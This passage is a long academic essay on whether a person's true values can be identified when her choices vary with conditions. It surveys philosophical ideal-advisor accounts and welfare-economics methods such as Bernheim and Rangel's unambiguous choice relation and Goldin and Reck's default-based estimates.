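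Philosophers have worked on a closely related question for more than a century, because many of them define what is good for a person as what she would want under ideal conditions. If one of them had found a neutral way to specify those conditions, the argument that choosing them is a value judgement would fail.

### What different philosophers idealise

In the nineteenth century, Henry Sidgwick suggested that a man's good is what he would desire if he accurately foresaw, and fully imagined, the consequences of everything he could do. Richard Brandt, Peter Railton, David Lewis and Michael Smith later proposed influential accounts of the same general kind:

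| Account | What determines a person's good | What it idealises |
|---|---|---|
| Brandt (1979) | What she would still desire after repeatedly and vividly going over every relevant fact | Information, vividness and logic |
| Railton (1986) | What she would want her actual self to want if she were fully informed and made no errors of reasoning | Information, vividness and reasoning about means |
| Lewis (1989) | What she would want to want if she imagined it as fully as possible | Imagination |
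| Smith (1994) | What she would want her actual self to do if she were fully rational | Information, imagination and the coherence of her desires |

Lewis wrote about value in general and Smith about reasons for action, but either account could be used to define a person's values.

Brandt called his procedure "cognitive psychotherapy" and described it as "value-free reflection". Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, explains that it draws on the accepted science of the person's day, publicly available evidence and logic. Loeb (1995) quotes Brandt's summary, "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic". If the procedure really is value-free, an observer could use it to pick ideal conditions without making a value judgement.

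The accounts differ in what they require of the person. Sobel (2009) points out in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that Lewis requires perfectly accurate powers of imagination but not knowledge of every truth. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a man who is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano. The man knows that the money would save several lives if he gave it to a malaria charity, and he would give it if he vividly imagined those lives. Lewis's conditions therefore favour the charity, while an account that required only true beliefs would favour the piano, since the man's beliefs are already true. The two accounts reach different verdicts even though they agree on every causal fact about him.

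### Presenting the facts

Brandt's procedure relies on vivid representation, and Velleman objects that a person can represent the same fact in many ways, with different effects on what she wants. The patient deciding about a drug could read that the side effect strikes one person in a hundred, look at a photograph of someone who has it, or watch a film about the 99 who don't, and all three would be accurate. Going through all of them doesn't help much, because someone has to decide how long she spends on each. She could divide her time in proportion to the odds by watching films about a hundred typical patients, one of whom has the side effect, but someone who thinks rare disasters deserve extra attention would say that this gives the risk too little.

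The order of a person's experiences may matter too. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and regularly turns its readers into egoists. Suppose a woman reads it at twenty and is converted. When her father falls ill, she nurses him resentfully and concludes that the book was right. If he had fallen ill before she read it, nursing him would have changed her so much that she would have found the book shallow. She reads the same book and nurses the same man in both histories, but ends up wanting opposite things. A causal model could trace both histories, but requiring her to be fully informed doesn't favour either.

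It is also unclear whether ideal conditions should include reading the novel, because she would call its effect brainwashing before reading it and insight afterwards.

### Comparing whole lives

To know which life would be best for her, a person would have to know what it is like to live each one. Rosati (1995) calls the imagined version of her who knows all this an "Ideal Advisor" and doubts that such an advisor could exist. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's article, explains this doubt by comparing two choices. Someone can compare licorice and peach ice cream because eating one doesn't change her tastes. But someone deciding whether to lead a sympathetic life or an obtuse one, insensitive to other people's feelings, is also deciding which sensibilities to develop. To appreciate both lives from the inside, her advisor would have to change so completely between them that she would have no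 settled character from which to prefer either.

In an earlier article, Sobel gave the example of first kisses. A person can't find out what each of her possible first kisses would be like by trying them all, because only one would be a first. *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the debate by the writer Gwern, describes two kinds of advisor that Sobel considers. One lives all the lives in sequence and remembers them, which spoils the later kisses. The other forgets each life before starting the next, but may judge the same two lives differently depending on which she has just led.

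An observer who has a simulation of the person's brain could solve part of this problem by starting a fresh copy for each life, so that every copy has its own first kiss. But each copy would have lived only one life. If the sympathetic copy and the obtuse copy each prefer the life they lived, the observer needs a rule for settling the disagreement.

Gwern replies that Sobel expects the advisor never to err, and that no moral theory could meet that standard. He cites a thesis by Stephen Campbell, who suggests comparing lives in pairs, using points to break ties, and accepting a ranking that is accurate but imprecise. Rough comparisons are possible, since, as one commenter on Gwern's summary observes, a day with a good book is better than a day with angry baboons. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks we can't compare lives at all, but it helps less when the person's character would change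 with the life she chose.

Norlin suggests a more modest ideal, in which the advisor knows only what the person is capable of knowing. He thinks Rosati might accept this, since she writes of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. These conditions don't require an impossible advisor. But grief is a form of emotional distress, so they would disqualify the widower's refusal to sell before anyone had asked whether his grief was part of what he valued.

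Rosati also asks why a person should care what her advisor wants. To grasp how much the person's bluntness hurts her friends, the advisor has to feel for them. If the person lacks empathy, the advisor's wishes may matter as little to her as someone else's craving for chocolate pie matters to a person who hates chocolate. Her ideals about what kind of person to be may also conflict with her present motives, and Rosati thinks full-information accounts neglect these ideals. Beaulieu answers in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that the ideals are among her motives, so the accounts can include them. They can, but someone still has to decide how much an ideal counts against the motives it conflicts with.

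### When idealising changes the answer

Suppose a student wants to look something up. A fully informed version of her would not want to, because she would already know the answer. If the student's good is whatever her fully informed self would want for herself, learning is never good for her. Shope (1978), in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*, named this kind of mistake the conditional fallacy. The mistake is to define a thing by what would happen under some condition, while overlooking that the condition would change the thing itself.

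Robertson (2003), in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, describes how accounts like Railton's avoid the conditional fallacy. These accounts ask what the informed self would want the actual self to do, so the informed self can recommend a trip to the library that she doesn't need herself. Robertson also discusses Sobel's example of a food with a "singular taste", which people are glad to have tried once but never want again. An advisor who has tasted it doesn't want any more, but she would tell her actual self to try it.

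Johnson (1997), in *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational*, argues that Smith's version of the advice view gives up the link between a person's reasons and her own motivation. Tubert, in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, replies that the advice depends so heavily on the actual person's psychology that the link survives. The advisor also has to wish the person well. According to *Against utilitarianism*, Sobel suggested that an advisor who had known far better lives might despise the actual person and wish her dead. If we stipulate that the advisor is benevolent, she needs to know what is good for the person, which is what we hoped to learn from the advice.

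Ordinary conversation can also change what it is supposed to reveal. The philosopher Kate Manne proposes that a person has a reason to do something only if she would be at least somewhat motivated to do it after talking it through with a wise, well-informed advisor. Hyun (2015), in *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*, objects with the case of Ms. Introvert, who gets lonely without company but is miserable if she has more than one conversation in a month. She is lonely now, and an old friend is in town, so she has an excellent reason to call. But after talking to the advisor, she would have had enough company and wouldn't want to call. Manne has suggested that the relevant conversation is sometimes very short, but that doesn't help if a few words are enough to exhaust Ms. Introvert.

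Experimenters face this problem too. An experimenter who sits with the widower until he is calm also gives him company, which may be part of what he was missing. An observer using a simulation could avoid some of these side effects. He could change what Ms. Introvert believes without anyone talking to her, so that she would be informed but still lonely. But the student can't be both informed and ignorant, so the observer has to decide which features of the actual person to preserve. Preserving Ms. Introvert's loneliness is an easy choice because it is her reason for calling. The observer would still have to decide whether to preserve the widower's grief, like her loneliness, or remove it, like the student's ignorance.

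### Why idealise at all?

In 2005, the philosopher David Enoch asked why anyone who thinks that desires determine a person's good should look beyond the desires she actually has. We check a watch's batteries because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows, so a flat battery can make the watch wrong. But if a person's wanting something makes it good for her, there seems to be no similar reason to improve the conditions in which she wants it. And if we improve them because the results look more plausible, we must already have some other standard for what is good for her.

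Sobel replies that desires based on a false picture are not really for the thing itself. A woman may want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. She wants the marriage as she imagines it. Accurate information would make her desire more truly a desire for the actual marriage, so someone who cares about desires has a reason to idealise them that doesn't depend on an independent standard of what is good for her.

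He compares this with a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers have her cleanse her palate between flavours, vary the order and make sure she is equally hungry for each. They can design the test without knowing or caring which flavour she will prefer, because they are trying to give her an accurate impression of how each flavour tastes.

This is a good defence of giving people information. It also shows that we can choose a procedure on principle, without adjusting it until it gives the answers we like. But the test requires only that the taster be *equally* hungry for each flavour, and doesn't specify how hungry she should be. If she prefers chocolate when she is hungry and lemon when she is full, two equally accurate tests will give different winners. Sobel's reason for idealising covers what a person understands about her options, but doesn't obviously extend to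 her mood, appetite or grief.

Enoch rejected the reply in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Dorsey thinks both sides have missed that subjectivism itself requires idealised desires, though not idealised in the usual way. In his original article, Enoch concedes that his argument doesn't count against philosophers who offer an idealised account as a revision of our ordinary idea of value, without claiming to describe it. An economist who needs a workable proxy for people's values could adopt such an account, but she would then be openly deciding what to treat as their values.

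### Letting the person choose

The observer may not have to pick the ideal conditions if he can ask the person which conditions she trusts and her answer stays the same across them. A driver will usually agree, both when exhausted and when rested, that her rested self is the better judge of whether to stop. But the widower may trust his grieving self while he grieves and his calmer self after taking the drug.

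Carlsmith finds three problems with relying on a person's own views about how to idealise her. She may have no settled view. Her views about which desires to have would overrule the desires themselves, although both are attitudes of the same person. And she could never be mistaken about the procedure, even if it would lead her to give up something she cherishes.

We could instead ask which procedure she would choose if she were idealised, but we would first need a procedure for idealising her. We might look for a procedure that she would approve of after going through it. Carlsmith objects that this test is too easy to pass, since a skilled brainwasher could also make his victims grateful.

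Carlsmith illustrates the difficulty by imagining a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This enhanced version knows everything relevant and wants to build vast arrays of mirrored machines, for reasons he can't explain to the original. He insists that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. The original can't tell whether the enhanced version has seen something precious or gone wrong. Carlsmith suspects that there may be no answer until he decides how far to defer to the enhanced version. On this view, a person partly creates her values by choosing which of her possible selves to listen to. Even perfect knowledge of her brain might reveal no settled values if she hasn't yet made that choice.

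### Would the conflicts disappear?

The argument starts from the fact that choices differ across conditions. They do in ordinary life, but they might differ less as conditions improved. Smith argued that fully rational people would all want the same things in the same circumstances. Carlsmith considers a weaker claim. His idealised selves may disagree about a great deal, but it seems unlikely that many of them would want to spend their lives eating bricks. An observer could then rule out that desire without deciding which idealisation is best. This would be progress, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem leaves every reward function possible.

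However, the amount of agreement depends on which conditions we include. A surgeon could make anyone want to eat bricks by rewiring their brain enough. Almost everybody would exclude the surgery, but that requires a rule about which conditions count. Any attempt to measure a person's welfare by agreement across conditions needs such a rule. Agreement among calm, informed choices also doesn't show that they should overrule the rest. The man with the resignation letter might always delete it when calm but would still send it when angry.

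### Could biology say which choice counts?

A causal model that included the functions of parts of the mind might do more than predict choices. A heart that can't pump is defective, and biologists can say so without making an ethical judgement. Ruth Millikan and other philosophers have argued that beliefs also have a function, which is roughly to represent the world, because accurate beliefs helped our ancestors survive. Similarly, the function of memory is to keep what we have learned available.

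If so, biologists could identify some choices as products of a failure. When a man drinks petrol because he thinks it is gin, his belief has failed to do what beliefs are for. When a shopper forgets the price she read a minute ago, her memory has failed. The history and workings of the brain would then give an observer a reason to disregard choices that result from such failures, and so to trust informed choices over misinformed ones.

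Biological functions are less helpful with emotions. Anger may have evolved to deter people from exploiting us, in which case the man's brain may have been working perfectly when he resigned. On the same theory, desires have the function of promoting whatever helped our ancestors reproduce. Someone who uses contraception frustrates the biological function of sexual desire, but few people would conclude that she is mistaken about what she values. We would need a reason to use biological function as the standard for beliefs but not for desires. The obvious reason is that we care about what the person wants by her own standards, and that concern doesn't come from biology.

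### Is it true by definition?

Perhaps what a person "values" means what she would choose if she were informed and thinking clearly. Norlin compares accounts of a person's good with a standard account of colour, on which a thing is yellow if it would look yellow to a certain kind of person under certain conditions. Choosing to judge colours in daylight rather than under an orange street lamp doesn't seem to be a value judgement. If "values" works in the same way, the rule for picking conditions is part of the word's meaning. Kleinberg and colleagues made such a rule part of the meaning of "preferences" when they defined them by deliberate choice.

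The meaning of the word "values" plausibly settles some of the conditions. Someone who says that the man with the glass values drinking petrol seems to have misunderstood the word. But people who understand it equally well disagree about whether the widower values selling his house or keeping it. We could define two terms and say that he "calmly values" selling it and "grievingly values" keeping it, and both statements could be true. If his daughter had the legal authority to decide for him, she would still have to choose which of the two to act on, and the definitions wouldn't help her choose. Less depends on the choice of conditions for judging colours. People who judged colours by street lamp would describe lemons differently, but they could translate their descriptions into ours, and no decision like the daughter's would depend on which description they used.

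### A smaller assumption

The claim that picks out ideal conditions may also be less normative than the argument implies. "People choose more in line with what they care about when they are rested" seems like something psychologists could test. They would need another measure of what people care about, such as later regret or satisfaction, and each of those has faults. Scientists had a similar problem with thermometers, since they couldn't check one without already knowing the temperature. They made progress by finding instruments that gave consistent readings and agreed with one another. If regret, satisfaction and choices made when rested mostly agreed, that would be some evidence that they all reflect the same thing. This would help less when the measures conflict, as with a widower who would be happier after selling the house but also ashamed of having sold it.

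Even a plainly normative assumption can be small. Armstrong and Mindermann feared that a sensible account of a person would have to record the size of every bias in every situation. Suppose an observer can see what the chocolate buyer chooses in 20 conditions. As with three conditions, the observer can settle her ranking by assuming only that her calm choice follows her preference. Any condition in which she chooses differently must then lead her away from what she prefers. The observer discovers these conditions by intervening, so nobody has to list her biases in advance.

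So one judgement about conditions can replace many judgements about mistakes, and we can learn much more from that judgement with counterfactual evidence than with a record of ordinary behaviour. But a simple rule may be wrong. If we followed the rule "trust the calm choice", we would conclude that the skier should go down the slope, and each exception we add to protect her is a further assumption.

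### Short questions

Armstrong has proposed a method that changes the person as little as possible. Its "one-step hypotheticals" are brief events, such as a question from a friend or an email, that would make her consider something she isn't currently thinking about. The observer works out how she would respond to each one if it were the first such event in a short period, perhaps a week. Some would raise questions new to her, such as whether a surviving tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. The method uses her first reaction, without making her vastly more intelligent beforehand.

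Keeping the interventions short avoids much of the trouble with novels and unrecognisable successors, but the answers can still disagree. *A small example of one-step hypotheticals* (Armstrong, 2019) describes someone who is asked what she would pay for a small violin. Her answers average about 5.5, but they vary with the time of day and with whether the question mentions, truthfully, that the violin is "handmade". When a reader asked whether such questions would reveal hidden preferences or force people to invent them, Armstrong said he expected a bit of both.

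Suppose, with simpler numbers, that the observer has four morning answers of 4, two midday answers of 6 and one evening answer of 9. The average of all seven is about 5.3. If each time of day counts equally, the average is about 6.3. If only her evening self's judgement counts, the result is 9. Armstrong would use her meta-preferences (her preferences about her preferences) to decide which self represents her and whether her fondness for handmade things is genuine or a passing feeling. But her meta-preferences may also vary with the time of day. She might trust her evening self in the morning, her morning self at midday and her midday self in the evening.

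The preference for short interventions also needs defending. Armstrong says that one or two real questions would change the person's attitude to the violin and taint any further answers. A commenter questioned whether the later answers were the tainted ones, because we usually expect people's opinions to improve as they think for longer. The first answer is better for recording the person as she is, but a later one may be better for finding out what she would think after proper consideration. The woman at the cheese stall did better with her first answer, although a juror might do better with a later one.

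### Distortions of value

Ku's proposal allows the person to change much more. Once the program has identified her beliefs and preferences, it looks for her "rational utility function", the one her own decision process would arrive at if it made better decisions while avoiding "unrelated distortions of value". These are decisions about what to value or how to decide, and they must be better by her own higher-order standards. A change in her values counts as a distortion if it comes from anything other than these decisions, such as noise, bias or mere association.

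A commenter asked how the program could distinguish a distortion from a value, since one person's bias may be another's taste. Ku answered that it needs no list of biases because the definition already separates the two. She takes no official position on which standards people have, though she suspects that they amount to some way of balancing principles and particular judgements. This is a considerable advantage because most of the content comes from the person, and two people with different standards can end up with different values.

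The definition still gives higher-order standards authority over ordinary wants. Suppose a woman loves romantic novels because she associates them with happy summers, and wishes she loved poetry because her parents sneered at anything else. Her wish is a standard for what to value, while her enjoyment rests only on an association, so the program may remove the enjoyment and keep the snobbery. Ku could reply that the woman may have another standard, such as not choosing her tastes to please her parents, which would overrule the first. That would give a more appealing answer, but if she has no such standard, many people would still say that the snobbery was the distortion.

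Ku acknowledges that the program has to simulate the person's future in particular circumstances, which would themselves influence the person. It therefore simulates many possible futures and combines their preferences by a kind of vote, but the rule for combining them is another choice. One commenter noticed that Ku's rule ranked outcomes without giving a way to compare a middling outcome with an even chance of the best or the worst, and Ku agreed to change it.

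The program also measures how closely each future self resembles the original, so that selves who have changed too much don't get a vote. Someone has to decide how much change is too much. A strict limit may exclude both the woman converted by the egoist novel and the one transformed by nursing her father, while a loose limit lets both vote.

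## Comparing choices across conditions without naming an ideal one

Several economists have tried to avoid judging which condition shows what a person really wants. They look for what her choices have in common across conditions, or for people whose choices don't depend on the condition.

### Choices that never conflict

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) describe every decision as a set of options paired with an ancillary condition. An ancillary condition is a feature of the situation that may affect what someone chooses but that the observer does not treat as relevant to how good the options are for her. Examples include when she decides, which option is the default, and any number she saw just before choosing.

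To separate conditions from options, Bernheim and Rangel imagine that a planner decides on the person's behalf. Whether a car is red or green matters in the same way whoever chooses it, so colour belongs to the options. Whether she chooses a week in advance no longer applies once the planner chooses, so it belongs to the condition. They accept that other analysts may draw the line elsewhere, which can change whether two choices conflict. The widower who won't sell his house would still be grieving if his daughter decided for him, so by this test his grief seems to belong to the options. Selling while grieving and selling after the grief has gone would then be different options, and his two choices would not conflict. But his daughter also couldn't use the choice he makes when calm to decide whether to sell now.

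Once the observer has decided which conditions count, option x ranks above option y if the person never chooses y when x is available in any of those conditions. Bernheim and Rangel call this the unambiguous choice relation.

Suppose a woman's old car breaks down. She can repair it, sell it for scrap or leave it at the roadside, and the observer treats her mood as an ancillary condition. She chooses to repair it both when she is calm and when she is hurried, so repairing ranks above scrapping. The observer then adds a third condition, in which she is angry, and she chooses to scrap it. With this condition included, neither repairing nor scrapping ranks above the other. Leaving the car at the roadside still ranks below both, because she never leaves it there when she could repair or scrap it.

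These rankings can't go round in a circle. If repairing ranked above scrapping, scrapping above abandoning and abandoning above repairing, then with all three on offer she could never choose any of them. But she has to choose something. (The argument requires the observer to know what she would choose from all three, and not just from each pair.)

The relation also never contradicts a choice she makes in a condition that counts, meaning that it never ranks another available option above the one she chose. Bernheim and Rangel prove that every other relation with this property ranks fewer pairs of options, because a relation that put x above y, when she sometimes chooses y with x available, would contradict that choice.

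### More conditions, fewer rankings

As the car example illustrates, adding conditions can remove rankings but can't create new ones. Let D be a set of conditions, and let D′ be a larger set that contains all of D, with the same options throughout. If x ranks above y under D′, she never chooses y when x is available in any condition in D′. That includes every condition in D, so x ranks above y under D too.

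Rankings involving new options can still appear, because those options bring new comparisons. The result is also limited to the strict relation. Bernheim and Rangel define a looser one, on which x ranks above y if she is sometimes willing to choose x but not y, and never the reverse. If she would take either when calm, adding a condition in which she would take only x ranks x above y on this looser relation.

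An observer with a simulated brain can test thousands of conditions, and each one can remove rankings. If he includes brain operations that could make the woman choose anything, no rankings will survive. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that inconsistencies across every conceivable situation might make choice "essentially useless as a normative guide". The extra evidence does show him that the earlier agreement depended on which conditions he had tried. But he can't use it to learn more about her values unless he first decides which conditions to leave out.

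It is also a further step to conclude that a person values x more than y because she never chooses y over x. Bernheim and Rangel don't take that step. They think a planner should respect choices because they are choices, not because they reveal something else. Treating unanimous choices as evidence of values is an assumption, and it can fail, as Rubinstein and Salant show with the example of a person who always displays the reverse of her true preference.

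Bernheim replies to that worry with the example of Norman, who never orders salad. An economist proposes that Norman really prefers salad but always acts from habit. If no setting would lead Norman to order salad, Bernheim sees no reason to believe the economist. The reply is persuasive in this case, but it too depends on which settings count, since brain surgery could make Norman order salad.

### Discarding misperceived choices

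Bernheim and Rangel's main remedy is to discard choices that people make while misperceiving their options. A person may have overlooked some options, forgotten relevant facts, or wrongly predicted what an option would lead to. Each ranking then has to hold across fewer conditions, so more rankings may hold.

Bernheim and Rangel would use evidence about cognition to decide which choices to set aside. Suppose a man chooses x when someone describes two options aloud, and y when part of the description is in writing. We should go by his choice of x if the room was dark, if an eye doctor certifies that he is blind, or if a brain scan shows damage to the circuits that process vision. In earlier work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel argued that addictive drugs disrupt a brain system that learns which cues predict rewards. On their account, an addict who sees something associated with the drug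 overestimates the reward to come. They would therefore set aside choices she makes in the presence of such cues and rely on the commitments she makes at other times.

Bernheim later defined a choice as a mistake if the person's understanding of her options conflicts with information available to her and she would have chosen differently had she understood them. Suppose Norma picks a yellow box because she remembers it as full of bananas, but it holds pears. If she would have picked the red box of apples after looking inside both, her choice was a mistake. If she would still have picked the yellow box, it wasn't, although she misremembered. This definition avoids the circularity he criticises because it doesn't mention true preferences.

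Regret alone doesn't show that a choice was a mistake. If Norma opens the yellow box and says she wishes she had taken the apples, her tastes may have changed since she chose. But if she says she had forgotten about the pears, she has identified a memory failure.

Bernheim describes a way to apply the definition to investments. One asset pays 6% a day on $10, compounded for 15 days, and another pays $24 after 15 days. They are worth almost the same, but someone who forgets about compounding will think the first pays only $19. Suppose Norman would pay $12 for the first and $15 for the second. The gap doesn't show which figure is wrong, or even that either is, because the two descriptions might lead him to weigh the same payment differently. If he also fails a test on compound interest, that is a reason to discard the $12 figure.

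The "misperceives" test combines facts with a normative assumption. What the yellow box contains and what Norma remembered are both facts. The normative assumption is that misremembering disqualifies her choice, but it is a mild one that Norma herself would almost certainly accept. In cases like hers, Bernheim and Rangel have replaced a dispute about values with a question that experimenters can answer.

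The test is less factual when the problem is attention. People buy less when shops display prices with sales tax included than when the tax is added at the till. In 2009, Chetty, Looney and Kroft treated the purchases people made when the displayed price left out the tax as the mistaken ones. Bernheim objects that their survey found that shoppers knew about the tax. Perhaps displaying it made people think about handing money to the government, which they minded more than handing it to the shop. He would accept evidence that shoppers call the tax to mind only when the label includes it. An observer with a brain model could supply that evidence, but would still have to say what a person must have in mind to count as perceiving an option correctly. Nobody thinks of everything, and even a shopper who remembers the tax may not be thinking about what else the money could buy.

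Bernheim's definition also depends on which information counts as available. Suppose a patient refuses a drug because she guesses that its risk is 20%, and nobody has told her the actual figure. Her guess doesn't contradict any information available to her, so her refusal is not a mistake in his sense. If she has an unread leaflet with the right figure in her bag, her refusal may be a mistake.

Many conflicts involve no misperception. The widower knows what his house is worth and what selling it would mean. Bernheim thinks economists have no objective ground for overruling people's judgement about outcomes they understand, so both of the widower's choices would count, and neither selling nor keeping the house would rank above the other.

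### People whose choices don't change

To apply the unambiguous choice relation, an observer must see or infer what the same person would do in several conditions. Goldin and Reck developed a method for cases where each person chooses only once. In the example of the company that wants to use its customers' data, their method showed that 40% of customers agree under either default, 35% refuse under either and 25% follow whichever default they face.

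Nobody can tell from a single choice whether a customer would have chosen differently under the other default. But if a default never drives anyone away, a customer who goes against it must be someone whose choice doesn't depend on it. Such customers are consistent, and the proportion of them who prefer to share their data is

40 / (40 + 35) ≈ 53%.

For the 25% who follow the default, Goldin and Reck offer two ways to estimate what they prefer.

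One way to estimate the preferences of customers who follow the default is to assume that they differ only in observable ways from consistent customers, who choose the same option whatever the default. If older customers are more likely both to follow defaults and to want privacy, researchers can calculate the preferences of consistent customers at each age and apply them to default followers of the same age. This fails if, say, people with little to hide don't bother to read the form.

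The other is to find something that changes how easily the default sways people without changing what they want. Goldin and Reck suggest time pressure. Suppose that when customers have to hurry, 30% agree under opt-in and 70% under opt-out:

| | Always agree | Always refuse | Follow the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Hurried | 30% | 30% | 40% |

Hurrying has turned 15% of customers into followers. Two thirds of this group (10% of all customers) otherwise agree to share and one third (5%) otherwise refuse, so two thirds of the group prefer to share. If the same fraction of the original followers prefer to share, about 57% of all customers do.

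That calculation assumes that hurry affects how people choose but not what they prefer (an exclusion restriction), and that hurry never makes a follower consistent. Researchers who study time pressure have had trouble establishing the first assumption, although it seems safer when people are ticking a box on a form than when they are giving to strangers.

People who follow the default can differ a good deal from everyone else. In data on workplace pensions, Goldin and Reck found that a sizable majority of consistent employees preferred to enrol, and that employees more sensitive to the default were more likely to prefer enrolling. Going by the consistent employees alone would therefore have understated how many employees wanted to enrol.

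### Reporting a range

An observer who doubts these assumptions can report every value that fits the weaker ones. Economists call this partial identification, and the range is an identified set. For the customers' data, it narrows as we add assumptions from top to bottom:

| Assumption added | Share of all customers who prefer to share |
|---|---|
| The default doesn't change preferences, and the groups facing each default are comparable | 0–100% |
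| Anyone who would choose the same way under both defaults prefers that option | 5–100% |
| Making an option the default never causes anyone to reject it | 40–65% |
| Followers are at least as likely as consistent customers to prefer sharing | 53–65% |
| Followers are exactly as likely to prefer it | 53% |

The lower limit is 5% because 40% agree under one default and 65% under the other, so at least 5% must agree under both. The upper limit is 100% because everyone else's choice might depend on the default, and all of them might prefer to share.

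Every row uses the same observed choices, so the range narrows only because of the assumptions. A reader who rejects the fourth assumption can stop at the third and still know that between 40% and 65% of customers prefer to share. The width of that range depends on how many customers the default sways. If it swayed only 2%, the range would be two points wide and the dispute about followers would hardly matter.

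A range can describe one person too. If the most someone will pay for an object varies from $3 to $5 depending on the condition, Bernheim concludes that owning it benefits her by at least $3 and at most $5. For the chocolate buyer, the range is $10 to $20. A friend who could get her the box for $8 should buy it, and one who would have to charge her $25 shouldn't. At $15, the friend can't tell whether she would be better off with the box, but many practical decisions don't need a more exact answer.

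Whether further conditions narrow such a range depends on what the observer assumes about them. Suppose she bids $21 when angry. Bernheim's range widens to $10–$21, because it covers every bid that counts. But suppose the observer assumes that no condition moves her bid by more than $6 from what the box is worth to her. The bids of $10 and $20 then put its worth between $14 and $16, and the angry bid narrows this to $15–$16. If he had assumed a limit of $4, the first two bids would have shown him he was wrong, because no value is within $4 of both.

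The same angry bid therefore makes one observer less certain and the other more certain. The second can use each bid as a measurement because he has a theory of how far conditions can distort her choices, whereas the first has no such theory and has to let every condition widen the identified set. More counterfactual evidence narrows that set only for an observer who has already assumed something about her mistakes.

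### A rational agent inside the person?

Goldin and Reck assume that every customer, even one who follows the default, prefers one of the options regardless of which is the default. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to a common practice that relies on preferences of this kind. Economists treat departures from rational choice as mistakes, then try to reconstruct the preferences people would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly. Infante and colleagues argue that economists who do this implicitly picture a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. They see no basis in psychology for that agent and little evidence about what it would want. They would rather policies help people choose than try to satisfy these reconstructed preferences.

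The chocolate buyer shows why this objection is strong. Even if she had a perfect memory, flawless logic and every fact about the box, and the number were taken away, she would still have to say what the chocolates are worth to her, and she can't derive a figure from logic. She might say $12 if she happens to think about her diet and $18 if she thinks about sharing them with her sister, without reasoning badly in either case. We could call one of these answers her purified valuation only if we assumed that something inside her had already settled which one it was.

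The philosopher Daniel Hausman questioned these criticisms, and Infante and colleagues answered him in *'On the Econ within'* (2016). Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, offers a different defence of purification. He distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. He argues that structural rationality can make sense of purification without an inner agent. A purified preference would then come from holding the person to a standard of coherence, not from finding a preference hidden in her head. That removes the dubious psychology, but incoherent attitudes can usually be made coherent in more than one way. For example, the buyer could settle on either $12 or $18 and be equally coherent.

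Bernheim agrees with much of the criticism and calls "true preferences" a fiction. He can report a range of $12 to $18, so his method doesn't need an inner agent to pick a single figure. Correcting Norma's memory of the boxes doesn't need one either, because it requires only that she would have chosen differently if she had remembered the pears. The objection is therefore much stronger against economists who use a theory of error to recover one exact preference than against those who accept a range.

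In a later book, *The Community of Advantage*, Sugden proposed judging policies by the opportunities they give people. Bernheim's *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021) answers Sugden's criticisms and argues that this alternative has its own limitations. Even if the proposal is a good guide to policy, it doesn't answer the question here, because a list of someone's opportunities doesn't show what she values. If the widower's daughter has to decide for him, she can't solve her problem by leaving the choice open.

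### Choosing which choice counts

Bernheim and Rangel use decisions that people reverse over time to explain why a person can't settle which of her choices should count by choosing between them. Suppose that on Monday a man picks fruit for Tuesday's lunch, but when lunch arrives he would pick cake. If his decision about which choice should count is to affect his lunch, he has to make it beforehand, when the cake isn't in front of him. But whether to favor judgments made in advance is the question he is trying to settle.

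We could ask him which of these decisions about his decisions we should trust, but he would have to answer that in some condition too. Bernheim and Rangel see no logical place to stop, and nothing guarantees that the answers will converge, since each new answer might reverse the previous one.

Sometimes a person gives the same answer in every condition about which condition to trust, like the driver who always trusts her rested self to decide whether to stop. Under the unambiguous choice relation, her answer is just one more choice, and her exhausted decision to drive on still counts. To discard that decision, the observer has to assume that her choices about conditions outrank her choices about driving.
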